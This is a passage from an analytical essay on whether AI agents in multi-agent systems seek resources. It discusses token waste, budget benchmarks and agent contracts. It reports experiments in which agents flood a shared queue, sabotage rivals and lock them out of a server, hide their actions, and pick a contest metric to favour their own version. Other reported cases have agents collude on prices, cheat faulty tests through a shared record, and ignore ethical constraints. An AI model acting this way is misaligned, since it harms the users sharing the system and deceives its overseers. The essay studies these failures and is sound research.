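As of May 2026, Zhang also found no method among the 84 surveyed works that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop. The systems stopped when an external check confirmed the answer or when they reached a fixed limit. An orchestrator that isn't penalized for further work has little incentive to stop early, and a fixed limit only caps the amount of unnecessary work it can do.

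### Longer reasoning when tokens are free

Similar waste occurs in single models. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning and wrote longer and longer answers as training went on. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., March 2025) found that a flaw in the training formula caused some of this kind of growth, so longer answers do not necessarily show that a model is learning to think harder.

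The formula compares several answers to the same question. It gives each answer an advantage, $A$, which is positive if the answer scored better than the group's average and negative if it scored worse. It then divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the answer, so each token in an answer of length $L$ gets

$$\frac{A}{L}.$$

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. If one has 1,000 tokens, training discourages each token with a weight of 0.001. If the other has 10,000 tokens, the weight is only 0.0001. The model therefore learns to avoid short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, and its wrong answers get longer. Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, and the model used tokens more efficiently without reasoning worse.

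This example shows the risk of inferring motives from token use. The model used more tokens because of an arithmetical bias in how it learned. It wasn't exploiting its grader, since long wrong answers earned no more reward than short ones.

K2.5's training formula doesn't have this bias, because it divides by the total number of tokens in a batch of answers and so gives every token the same weight. But removing the bias doesn't add a penalty for using more tokens. Without such a penalty, training still favors a longer answer if it is even slightly more likely to be right.

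Moonshot AI's developers dealt with this separately, using a method they call Toggle. For each problem, they set a token budget based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers. Training then alternates between two phases. In the first, a correct answer that exceeds the budget gets no reward if the model already solves that problem often enough. In the second, the model can use as many tokens as the system allows. The developers included the second phase because models trained only under strict budgets still cut their reasoning short when they later had more tokens.

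The Kimi Team tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking. It reduced output by 25 to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Much of what it removed was repeated checking and mechanical calculation. As a rough measure, about a quarter of the model's tokens were slack, or a discretionary budget. The developers could recover them by retraining the model, without having to negotiate with it.

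It is less clear whether these savings extend to a swarm. The published formula for the orchestrator's reward has no term for tokens. Even if Moonshot AI also used Toggle on the orchestrator, Toggle might count only the orchestrator's own output, because the training method treats the subagents' work as part of the environment. Some later work does penalize token use in group training. *s$^3$* (2026), which trained teams of four small language models, included a token penalty with a weight of 0.25 in its settings. A penalty trains agents to use fewer tokens, whereas the token caps discussed later only stop them at a limit.

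### Habits that carry over between tasks

A habit of heavy token use would matter more if a model learned it in training and then applied it everywhere. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total training compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

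An example shows why this is plausible. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 10,000 training attempts. If every attempt is on the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind of task can be rewarded 10,000 times. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, the trick can be rewarded only 100 times, while a habit that helps on every task can still be rewarded 10,000 times.

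Using more compute could be a habit of this general kind. Reading another source, checking a result again or starting another subagent helps at least a little on many tasks, and training usually doesn't penalize it. A model trained on a wide variety of such tasks might therefore learn to use as much compute as it can get. This is an inference from the framework, which van der Weij and colleagues illustrate with reward-seeking, not compute. By the same reasoning, if every task penalized token use, using fewer tokens would be the strategy that worked everywhere.

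Heavy use also doesn't automatically lead to overclaiming. To learn to ask for 400,000 tokens, a search subagent that always uses its full 300,000 would probably need training tasks in which it could request a larger budget and did better when it got one.

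## Anthropic's experiments: agents competing over a job queue and a server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments in which agents, unlike Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, had rivals for a resource. The company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous behavior, gave agents a crowded job queue in one experiment and incompatible instructions for the same server in the other. Anthropic mentions no orchestrator in either case, so the agents were probably peers rather than subagents, with nobody above them to divide the resource or settle a dispute.

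### 2.4 million requests and 117 jobs

In the queue experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they soon started background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic describes the experiment in a few sentences and omits the number of agents, the model, the number of runs and the exact instructions, so the total is hard to interpret. At that rate, one background program would need about 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, while a hundred would need about 13 minutes. It is also unclear how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had taken turns. If the limit was 120, the flood blocked almost no jobs, but if it was 10,000, the flood blocked nearly all of them.

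The agents' instructions are the most important missing detail for judging their motives. An agent that floods the queue is doing its task if it was told only to get its jobs through as fast as possible, however badly this turns out for everyone, but not if it was told to keep the queue usable. But telling agents to protect the queue might not have prevented the flood, since Huang and colleagues' agents overloaded their shared server even when the prompt put staying within capacity first.

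Anthropic blames the flood partly on the agents' similarity. Copies of one model tend to make the same decision in the same situation, so if one agent makes a bad decision, most of the others probably will too. In another experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name.

Similar agents can overload a shared resource even when none of them benefits from the overload. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, three or four agents repeatedly chose whether to request a unit of a limited supply, and an agent lost a point if it requested one in a round when the supply was overloaded. Smaller models overloaded the supply 53.8% of the time and larger models 72.5%, although the comparison between sizes was not fully controlled. Agents choosing at random, with the right probability, would have overloaded it 26% to 31% of the time,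 depending on the setup. In Anthropic's queue, similar agents probably also had a reason to send more requests than their rivals.

### Why more requests pay

Suppose a pool of computing time is worth 100, and the system divides it in proportion to the agents' bids. Each agent pays its own bid, however much it receives. If an agent bids $x$ and the others bid $Y$ in total, its gain is

$$100\,\frac{x}{x+Y} - x.$$

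With two agents, the best reply to a bid of 25 is also 25. The agent then gets half the pool, worth 50, and keeps 25 after paying. A bid of 20 or 30 would leave it with about 24.5. With $n$ agents, the bid from which nobody wants to move is

$$x = 100\,\frac{n-1}{n^2}.$$

Ten agents therefore bid 9 each, receive 10 each and keep 1 each. Together they spend nine tenths of the pool's value, while two agents would spend half.

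Whether this spending is wasted depends on what the agents bid with. If they bid credits, an orchestrator can collect them and nothing is lost. But if they bid by sending requests, each one uses bandwidth and processor time that nobody can recover. A job queue can work much like this. If a free place goes to whichever request arrives next, an agent that sends twice as many requests as its rival is about twice as likely to get it.

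Economists call this a Tullock contest, after the same Gordon Tullock whom Niskanen credited with the insight behind the all-or-nothing offer. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a general formula for what each of $k$ rivals keeps of a prize $R$:

$$R\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{k-1}{k^2}\,\tau\right).$$

Here $\tau$ measures how strongly the division favors larger bids, because each agent's share is proportional to its bid raised to the power $\tau$. Once $\tau$ reaches $k/(k-1)$, the rivals keep nothing on average. For a pool worth 100, the formula implies the following:

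| How the system divides the pool | Total spent by two agents | Total spent by ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equally, whatever the bids ($\tau = 0$) | 0 | 0 |
| By the square root of each bid ($\tau = 0.5$) | 25 | 45 |
| In proportion to the bids ($\tau = 1$) | 50 | 90 |
| By the square of each bid ($\tau = 2$) | 100 | 100 |

A designer can therefore reduce the waste by making the division depend less on bids, but the division will then also respond less to real differences in need.

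The example assumes that each request reduces the agent's payoff by some amount $c$. Ten agents then send $9/c$ requests each, which is 90 in total when $c$ is 1 and 9,000 when $c$ is 0.01. If $c$ is zero, an agent can always win a larger share by sending more requests, so only the hardware sets a limit. The agents in Anthropic's experiment may have been close to this case, because a background program can keep sending requests without the model writing another token.

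A fee for each request would reduce the number of requests, but it wouldn't make the agents better off. In the example, they spend 90 of the pool's 100 whether the fee is 1 or 0.01. Rules that make overclaiming unprofitable, like those for shared clusters, address the incentive more directly.

Anthropic recommends shared queues for teams of agents that work independently for long periods, so the experiment resembles a design in use. Some systems avoid the contest by having agents claim tasks. In a project where several Claude agents worked on the same code, an Anthropic engineer had each agent claim a task by writing a small file with the task's name in a shared folder. An agent then needs one request per task instead of thousands. However, this rule could make hoarding easy, since an agent could claim ten tasks and work on one.

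Agents also have to obey such a rule. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a shared credit for paid software services, which agents can use up while each reasonably pursues its own user's goal. It argues that the system has to enforce restraint, because an agent that holds back loses out to agents that don't. If only one agent in the job queue had held back, it would have sent one request and probably never run its job.

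### Prompts that lead agents to hold back

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had language models play the proportional-bidding game. When told to maximize their gain in the current round and ignore the future, the agents converged on the bids the theory predicts. For two agents and a pool worth 2, that is 0.5 each, equivalent to 25 each for a pool worth 100.

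Agents prompted to maximize their total gain over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When the prompt didn't include the length of the game, the agents seemed to switch between short-term and long-term play, and their bids became unstable.

Another prompt, which explained that if all agents cut their bids by the same factor, each would get the same share for less money, led to real cooperation. In one game, an agent cut its bid from 0.5 to 0.1 while its rival went to 0.2. The first agent received only a third of the pool, but its gain rose from 0.50 to 0.57. It kept its bid at 0.1 because both agents would gain 0.90 if the rival matched it. Over repeated games, the pair came close to the highest possible combined gain.

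This shows that a model can hold back from a bidding war, but most of the strategy came from the prompt, which advised agents to signal with a low bid, match a rival that did the same and punish one that didn't. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents would discover restraint on their own.

The cooperation was also fragile. It failed in larger groups when agents saw only the total of all bids, not each agent's bid, although the total was enough to calculate their own gains. In a related game about how much to produce, an agent became more selfish as the last round approached. Subagents often face both conditions. An agent in a crowded queue may see only how long the queue is, and a subagent that ends with its task has few later rounds in which to benefit from cooperating.

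A sponsor may not want the agents to cooperate anyway. If agents bid by sending requests, lower bids save resources, but if they pay the sponsor in credits, an agreement to bid low is collusion. In a pricing experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Niskanen expected bureaus to make similar agreements, so he proposed antitrust rules for them.

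Short-sightedness can hurt agents even when they will need the resource later. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model share an energy reserve that partly refilled each round, in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Each agent's objective was to keep its own electricity service running, and the agents couldn't communicate. They preserved the reserve when their total need was no greater than the most it could refill in a round. When their need was 20% above that maximum, their requests averaged 21% above it in the first 12 rounds, and the reserve soon fell below the level at which it refilled fastest.

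Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would have sustained the reserve if they gave substantial weight to later rounds, so the agents could have done better without becoming less selfish. The real agents acted as if they cared mostly about the present. Their only reason to want energy was to keep their service running, so they overused it in pursuit of their assigned task and made that task harder.

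### Three languages on one server

Anthropic's server experiment gave agents goals that they couldn't all achieve. In each episode, the researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held the back end of a Python program, the part users don't see. The researchers assigned each agent a different language in which to rewrite that back end and didn't tell it about the other agents. They ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. They had seen similar behavior in real use.

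The agents soon noticed that something was interfering with their work. Agents of every model Anthropic tested assumed the interference was deliberate and began to sabotage the others' versions while protecting their own. Some hid what they were doing, and in many runs one agent ended the conflict by shutting the others out of the server.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | What happened |
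|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Passivity | All agents but one refused to continue |
| Truce | All agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way |
| No settlement | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

Mythos 5, the most recent Mythos model in the test, reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

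The 98% figure measures how the runs ended, not how often Mythos 5 agents excluded one another along the way. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent shut the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. A team using Mythos 5 on a real server might therefore still lose work or be interrupted before the agents reached a truce.

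In many truces, the agents removed the harmful code they had written, apologized in notes to one another and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. One agent, writing in Rust, looked for measures that would appear neutral but probably favor Rust. It warned itself in its reasoning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping." The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

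The contest is the part of the experiment most like bureau politics. The Rust agent probably had more information about its version's strengths than anyone judging the contest would, and it tried to use that information in choosing the test. Niskanen's bureau uses its private knowledge of costs in a similar way. But the agent was trying to get its version to win, not to get a bigger share of computing time.

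Agents can share a project without fighting. The Frontier Red Team also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by having each agent stick to its own files. In another test, 45 agents, each with its own machine and access to a shared forum, looked for flaws in 15 software projects. They specialized and reviewed one another's findings, and Anthropic reports no sabotage. Agents in the server experiment couldn't avoid conflict by dividing the work, because one agent's success meant another's failure.

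An orchestrator could usually prevent such a conflict by not assigning three languages, or end it by choosing one, but it might not do this well. In the game experiment, making one agent chief executive had little effect on the result, though the games were bad mainly because they were confusing and hard to play, not because agents fought.

### Constraints that get lost when work is divided

An orchestrator can also cause problems by leaving something out of its instructions. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with cooperative teams on ten business-consulting tasks and two programming tasks. Each task set a business goal against an ethical concern. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting tasks, their business scores were 0.55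 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and their ethics scores were 0.48 lower.

Single agents scored higher on ethics partly because they refused the consulting tasks more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But refusals accounted for only about 22% of the ethics gap on those tasks. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical.

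The researchers read the agents' records to find out why. In the teams, a manager divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, tended to ignore any concern that their instructions didn't mention. A single agent had to consider the whole problem. For example, one task was to recommend news articles that would get many views, and false stories were more popular in the dataset. Single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards against misinformation, while the teams mostly used a language model alone.

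Other agents did little to correct this. In the consulting teams, agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. In the programming teams, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work. A subagent that checks others' work may therefore be a weak defense against waste, especially if its instructions don't mention cost.

A token limit could get lost in the same way. Suppose a user tells the assistant researching the minimum wage to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The orchestrator then tells the search subagent to find every relevant study but leaves out the user's condition. The subagent will keep reading after the evidence is clear, without disobeying any instruction it received.

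Applying this result to tokens is an inference, because Shen and colleagues say they did not study agents competing for resources. Their result also depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and in a programming task about treating hospital patients, but it did not shrink in the news task. The two OpenAI models they tested mostly showed no gap.

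### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents that share a record may also learn bad habits from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to cheat and to report a problem they couldn't solve. In most of the experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs, marked as accepted or rejected.

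When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the main team experiment, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work. Results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

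Vaid offers two explanations, which could both be true. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, or they may learn from the record a method that works. Only the first explanation would apply to an inflated budget request, since an agent doesn't need an example to learn how to write a larger number. If the search subagent asked for 300,000 tokens when it needed 200,000, and the coding subagent could see that the orchestrator had agreed, the coding subagent might take this as permission to ask for more too. Nobody has tested this, and the experiments covered only cheating on programming problems.

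The habit also weakened when agents were replaced. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of the time for those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A short-lived subagent is therefore less likely to carry such a habit into its next job than a teammate that keeps its memory. But if the shared record survives, the next group of agents may read the same bad example.

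### The task or the resource

Of the five signs of budget-seeking, the two Anthropic experiments clearly produced overuse and exclusion:

| Sign | Job queue | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaiming | Unclear, because agents may have repeated honest requests | Not reported |
| Overuse | Yes, because the agents flooded a system with limited bandwidth | Yes, because agents spent time and compute on sabotage |
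| Hoarding | Not reported | Not reported |
| Exclusion | Perhaps as a side effect of the flood | Yes, on purpose |
| Padding | Unclear, because the background programs added traffic but may have helped each agent's own jobs | Not reported |

An agent that asks 20,000 times to run one job is still asking for only one job's worth of computing, so the large number of requests in the queue isn't overclaiming. Agents would have had to invent work to pad their requests in the way seen in Kimi K2.5, where an orchestrator created needless subagents.

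The assigned task explains the server conflict better than a desire for the server itself does. Each agent had to get its own version running, and the others kept getting in the way. Many agents later gave up control, including some that had shut out their rivals. An agent that valued control for its own sake would have had little reason to do that. One Mythos Preview agent considered shutting out the others and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues," but weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the program unusable.

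The reasons agents write down may leave out the real causes of their behavior, so their actions are better evidence. Other tests of the same model are consistent with the stated reasons, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions "in service of a user's goals," and that its internal activity represents these actions as transgressive when it takes them. This would mean that the agents pursue their assigned tasks too aggressively, which can still do a lot of damage.

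The researchers could make the test cleaner by repeating it on a server that can run all three versions side by side, and telling the agents so. If the agents then stopped excluding one another, the conflict between their tasks would have been the cause. If they continued even though it didn't help their tasks, a desire for control would become a more plausible explanation.

For the job queue, the agents' motive is harder to judge because their instructions are unknown. They sent requests to get their jobs through, which suggests that they used the queue to get the work done. A record of what they did after the system accepted their last job would help to settle this. An agent that stopped sending requests was using the queue to finish its work, while one that kept its place with no jobs left to run was hoarding.

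## Agents with a fixed budget: two benchmarks and Agent Contracts

The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue had rivals, but a model can also overuse a budget without rivals because it is bad at deciding what to spend tokens on. Two benchmarks published in the summer of 2026 measure this skill. Agent Contracts, a framework from January 2026, relies less on the agents' judgment because it enforces a limit on each agent.

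### Six problems on one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models contests of six problems that shared one budget. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium ones and a hard one, and the model could skip any of them. There were 50 contests each in mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. In one version, models worked without tools on a budget of output tokens. In the other, they could run code, and each computation used up part of the budget.

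Some models write much more than others, so the researchers first measured how much each one used without a limit. They then allowed it 80% of that amount (moderate pressure) or 20% (strong pressure).

They compared each result with the best the same model could have done. To find it, they ran every problem separately at five budget levels, five times each, and recorded how often the model succeeded. A program then checked all 46,656 ways to give each of the six problems one of these levels or nothing. Of those that fit the total budget, it chose the one with the most expected correct answers.

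Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for three problems. It always solves A with 2,000 and B with 3,000. It solves C half the time with 5,000 and always with 8,000. The ideal allocation is 2,000 for A, 3,000 for B and 5,000 for C, for an expected 2.5 correct answers. A model that starts with C and spends the 8,000 tokens needed to guarantee a correct answer has only enough left for A, so it gets 2.

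The ideal allocation did better in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. The comparisons covered six models, both versions, both levels of pressure and all three subjects. Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 correct answers out of six.

Under strong pressure, the most common failure was spending the budget on the wrong problems. Among problems that the ideal allocation would have funded, this accounted for 42% of GLM-5.2's misses, 59% of Claude Opus 4.8's, 66% of GPT-5.5's and 95% of Hy-3's in the version with tools. Without tools, models tended to spend more on whichever problem came first. That problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output under strong pressure, although an even share would be 16.7% and the order was unrelated to difficulty.

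Under moderate pressure, four of the six models most often failed by stopping partway through a problem they had solved when it was presented by itself. They used too few resources on these problems, which hardly fits with resource-seeking.

Some of the gap is unavoidable because the ideal allocation relies on hindsight, and a model in a contest can't know in advance how much of the budget each problem will need. An equal split would also have beaten three or four of the six models under moderate pressure without tools (the paper gives both numbers), but that comparison is generous too, because it counts a problem as solved if any of 25 separate runs solved it with a sixth of the budget.

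A test of a simple rule gives better evidence that models waste part of their budget. The researchers made three models try every problem once before using more of the budget on any one problem. This raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's programming score under strong pressure from 2.60 to 4.10, compared with an ideal of 4.90, and the other two models also improved at programming. In mathematics and abstract reasoning, the rule sometimes lowered scores. Wang and colleagues think it helps with programming because tests show whether more work on a problem is likely to help.

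Newer models may do better. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents that make payments, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 completed every task in the budget group, while weaker models completed 74% to 93%. But keeping purchases within a budget is probably easier than dividing a budget among problems of unknown difficulty. In R³-Bench, models' general capability did not predict how well they allocated their budgets.

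### Building tools too soon

*ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether models invest sensibly in reusable tools. A model sees 60 problems of eight types, one at a time, and can build at most three tools. Each tool earns a point for the current problem and for every later problem of the same type. Three of the types each have a 28% chance of coming up, and the other five each have a 3% chance. The model knows that there are eight types but not how common they are, so it makes sense to wait until a type comes up again before building a tool for it.

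The researchers presented the same sequences in four ways. In the most abstract, the model sees colored balls and decides whether to keep a color. In the fullest, it writes scripts and runs them on later problems. The table shows how often a model that committed to a type did so the first time it saw it:

| Model | Colored balls | Number problems, no code | Code required but not checked | Working scripts |
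|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models were patient when choosing colored balls, but almost never when they had to write working scripts. GPT-5.4-mini's 88% is based on few scripts, because it wrote none in 13 of the 24 sequences. Both GPT models ran with reasoning turned off in both tasks, so that setting alone doesn't explain the difference.

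On these sequences, waiting for a second appearance would earn 43.0 points on average, compared with 34.6 for committing at first sight. But the researchers had made sure that a rare type appeared among the first three problems. An agent that knew only what the models were told would expect 37.0 points from waiting and 36.7 from committing immediately, so committing early was not clearly unreasonable. The puzzle is why the same model, with the same information, waited in one version but not in the other.

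A further experiment with Haiku produced much clearer overuse. The researchers told it that building a tool would deduct 24 points. A type that appears on the first turn should come up about 13 more times, so building a tool for it loses about 10 points on average, while a model that never builds anything scores zero. When Haiku could build up to five tools and had to write code, it lost 68.5 points per sequence. It lost 61.8 even with colored balls, where the deduction made it wait longer but didn't stop it from building tools. Charging subagents for tokens may fail in the same way, because a charge only deters an agent that weighs it against the benefit.

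Wang and Xu suspect that training causes the haste. Coding datasets usually consist of unrelated problems with separate rewards, so a script has no value once the problem is solved. Wang and Xu also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on the abstract game. Its rate of committing at first sight fell from 74% to 6%, but the improvement disappeared when they gave the model number problems. They suggest having one agent decide whether a tool is worth building and another write it. An orchestrator and a coding subagent could divide the work this way, though nobody has tested whether it helps.

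The models in these benchmarks wasted resources with no rival to beat and no sponsor to deceive, so waste alone does not show that an agent is seeking resources as a bureau might seek a larger budget. If the search subagent in the minimum-wage example uses 300,000 tokens where 200,000 would do, poor judgment may be the whole explanation. The pattern of its mistakes could help show whether poor judgment or resource-seeking is responsible. An agent with poor judgment should sometimes spend too little, as the models in R³-Bench did, while an agent that seeks resources should err mostly toward spending too much.

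### Dividing one million tokens by contract

If models allocate badly, a designer can set limits for them. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, define a contract with seven parts,

$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi).$$

For the search subagent, a contract might look like this:

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | Input | The question about the minimum wage |
| $O$ | Output and its minimum quality | A list of studies with sources |
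| $S$ | Permitted skills and tools | Web search, but not running code |
| $R$ | Resource limits | 300,000 tokens and 60 searches |
| $T$ | Time limit | 30 minutes |
| $\Phi$ | Criteria for success | Every study is relevant and has a source |
| $\Psi$ | Conditions that end the contract | Success, a limit reached or cancellation |

An orchestrator can issue contracts like this to its subagents, but the budgets it grants can't add up to more than its own. It first sets aside a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, for coordination and surprises. It can then divide the rest equally or in proportion to how much work it expects each task to take. If $\omega_j$ is the weight of subagent $j$'s task, $B$ the whole budget and $B_{\text{reserve}}$ the reserve, the proportional grant is

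$$b_j = \frac{\omega_j}{\sum_k \omega_k}\,(B - B_{\text{reserve}}).$$

Suppose the orchestrator has one million tokens and keeps 15% in reserve. It gives the search, coding and checking tasks weights of 6, 7 and 4. The weights total 17, so each unit of weight gets 50,000 of the remaining 850,000 tokens. When a subagent finishes, its unused tokens return to the pool and the orchestrator can grant them to another subagent, whereas a federal agency's unused money expires.

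| | Search | Coding | Checking | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial division | 300,000 | 350,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Search finishes after using 240,000 | 240,000 | 350,000 | 200,000 | 210,000 |
| Coding receives another 100,000 | 240,000 | 450,000 | 200,000 | 110,000 |

Every row adds up to one million. The same rule applies when a subagent starts its own helpers. If the search subagent starts three, their budgets have to fit within its 300,000, so adding helpers doesn't increase the total. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator could increase its total by adding subagents, because each new one came with up to 100 steps of its own.

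### What happens at the limit

A contract limits an agent in two ways. Prompts tell the agent how much it has left, but the agent may ignore them. A separate program adds up what the agent has used after each action and stops it when it reaches a limit, even if the task is unfinished.

This program can't stop a call to the model partway through, because it learns the number of tokens only when the call ends. A search subagent that has used 299,000 tokens can start another call, use 50,000 more, and finish at 349,000. If a call can use up to $m$ tokens, a subagent with a grant of $b$ can spend almost $b + m$. Three subagents working at the same time could together exceed their grants by almost $3m$. With 150,000 tokens still in reserve, the total is certain to stay within one million only if $m$ is at most 50,000.

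A designer can reduce the risk by capping the length of each answer and checking the length of the input before each call. Without these precautions, the system can exceed its budget even if the budget is divided correctly.

### Four experiments

Ye and Tan tested contracts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which are now old models:

| Task | With contracts | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
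| 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it | 50,000 tokens and at most 3 rounds | No token limit and at most 6 rounds | 3,461 tokens on average, down from 34,606; 52.9% solved, down from 60.0% |
| 50 research topics, with three agents working in sequence | 100,000 tokens divided among the agents, and limits on tools | No limits | No division exceeded the total; quality varied less |
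| 50 logic puzzles | Three contracts, with time limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds | The contracts compared with one another | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |
| 24 crisis messages, with one agent | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds | Neither | 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality |

The token limit didn't cause the most striking result, the 90% cut in tokens on the programming problems. With contracts, the variance in token use was 10.1 million, so the standard deviation was about 3,200 tokens. Among 70 runs, none can be more than about 8.3 standard deviations above the average. The largest run therefore used at most about 30,000 tokens, well short of the 50,000 limit.

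The savings must have come from the other differences. Agents with contracts had half as many rounds, and their prompts showed their remaining budget. Calls fell by half, so they must also have become much shorter. The baseline's standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, so its high average was partly due to a few runs that used far more tokens than the rest. The agents solved 37 problems with contracts and 42 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss.

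In the research experiment, the software checked every division of a budget before granting the shares, so the absence of overspending in delegation shows mainly that the check worked. One agent still exceeded its share, using 56,000 tokens on a grant of 40,000 before the program stopped it. Quality was steadier than in the baseline largely because the baseline had one disastrous result, and without that case the evidence for steadier quality is weak.

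The logic puzzles show that a tight limit can cause failures. With the 30-second contract, 30% of the attempts failed and 26% ran out of time. If every timeout counted as a failure, only 4% of the attempts ended in a wrong answer. The contracts with more time also allowed more reasoning, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra time from the effect of extra reasoning.

A limit can help an agent finish. In the crisis-message task, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract completed the task.

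### The $47,000 loop

Ye and Tan open their paper with a story about a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces the story to GetOnStack, a company that was developing a product to prevent such failures. The weekly costs in this account are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to only $25,658.

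The $47,000 bill is best treated as an anecdote, though later retellings have made it look better established than it is. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls it a real-world incident and presents code for a workflow in which a verification step always sends the work back to an analysis step. This is a plausible cause of an endless loop, but the code is a reconstruction.

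Endless loops are a real problem, though. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) found that 47 software projects had flaws that could cause them, and 69% of the flaws were missing limits on retries, tool calls or turns in a conversation. Loops don't always use many tokens. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers induced two agents to keep replying to each other for at least nine days, and the exchange used only about 60,000 tokens.

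Two agents stuck in a loop keep using resources because each is only answering the other's last message, not because either is seeking more. A limit on the number of turns would fix the problem without changing either agent's goal.

### What a hard limit cannot do

A hard limit stops overspending, but it doesn't show which subagent needs more budget. Suppose the search and coding subagents both reach their limits. With another 50,000 tokens, the search subagent would read studies that add nothing, while the coding subagent would finish a program that is useless half-done. Their spending records look the same, so the orchestrator has to examine their work or find out what a little more budget would achieve.

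Limits can also lead agents to ask for more when the orchestrator next divides the budget. One of Ye and Tan's methods lets agents request a share, with caps to prevent overclaiming, but their experiments used budgets set in advance. A coding subagent that once ran out just before finishing has good reason to ask for more next time, if it has a record of that run or if the developer trains on the result. Google's engineers set high memory limits on shared clusters for much the same reason.

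A cap reduces this problem without removing it. Suppose the search, coding and checking subagents need 300,000, 350,000 and 200,000 tokens, which is exactly the 850,000 available. If requests exceed that total, the orchestrator reduces them all in proportion. The search subagent can then gain by exaggerating:

| What the search subagent requests | Search receives | Coding receives | Checking receives |
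|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (the truth) | 300,000 | 350,000 | 200,000 |
| 450,000, with no cap | 382,500 | 297,500 | 170,000 |
| 450,000, capped at 400,000 | 357,900 | 313,200 | 178,900 |

Even with the cap, both honest subagents get less than they need. The total stays within the limit in every row, so a monitor that checks only for overspending would find nothing wrong. Preventing this takes a strategy-proof rule or independent evidence of what each subagent needs.

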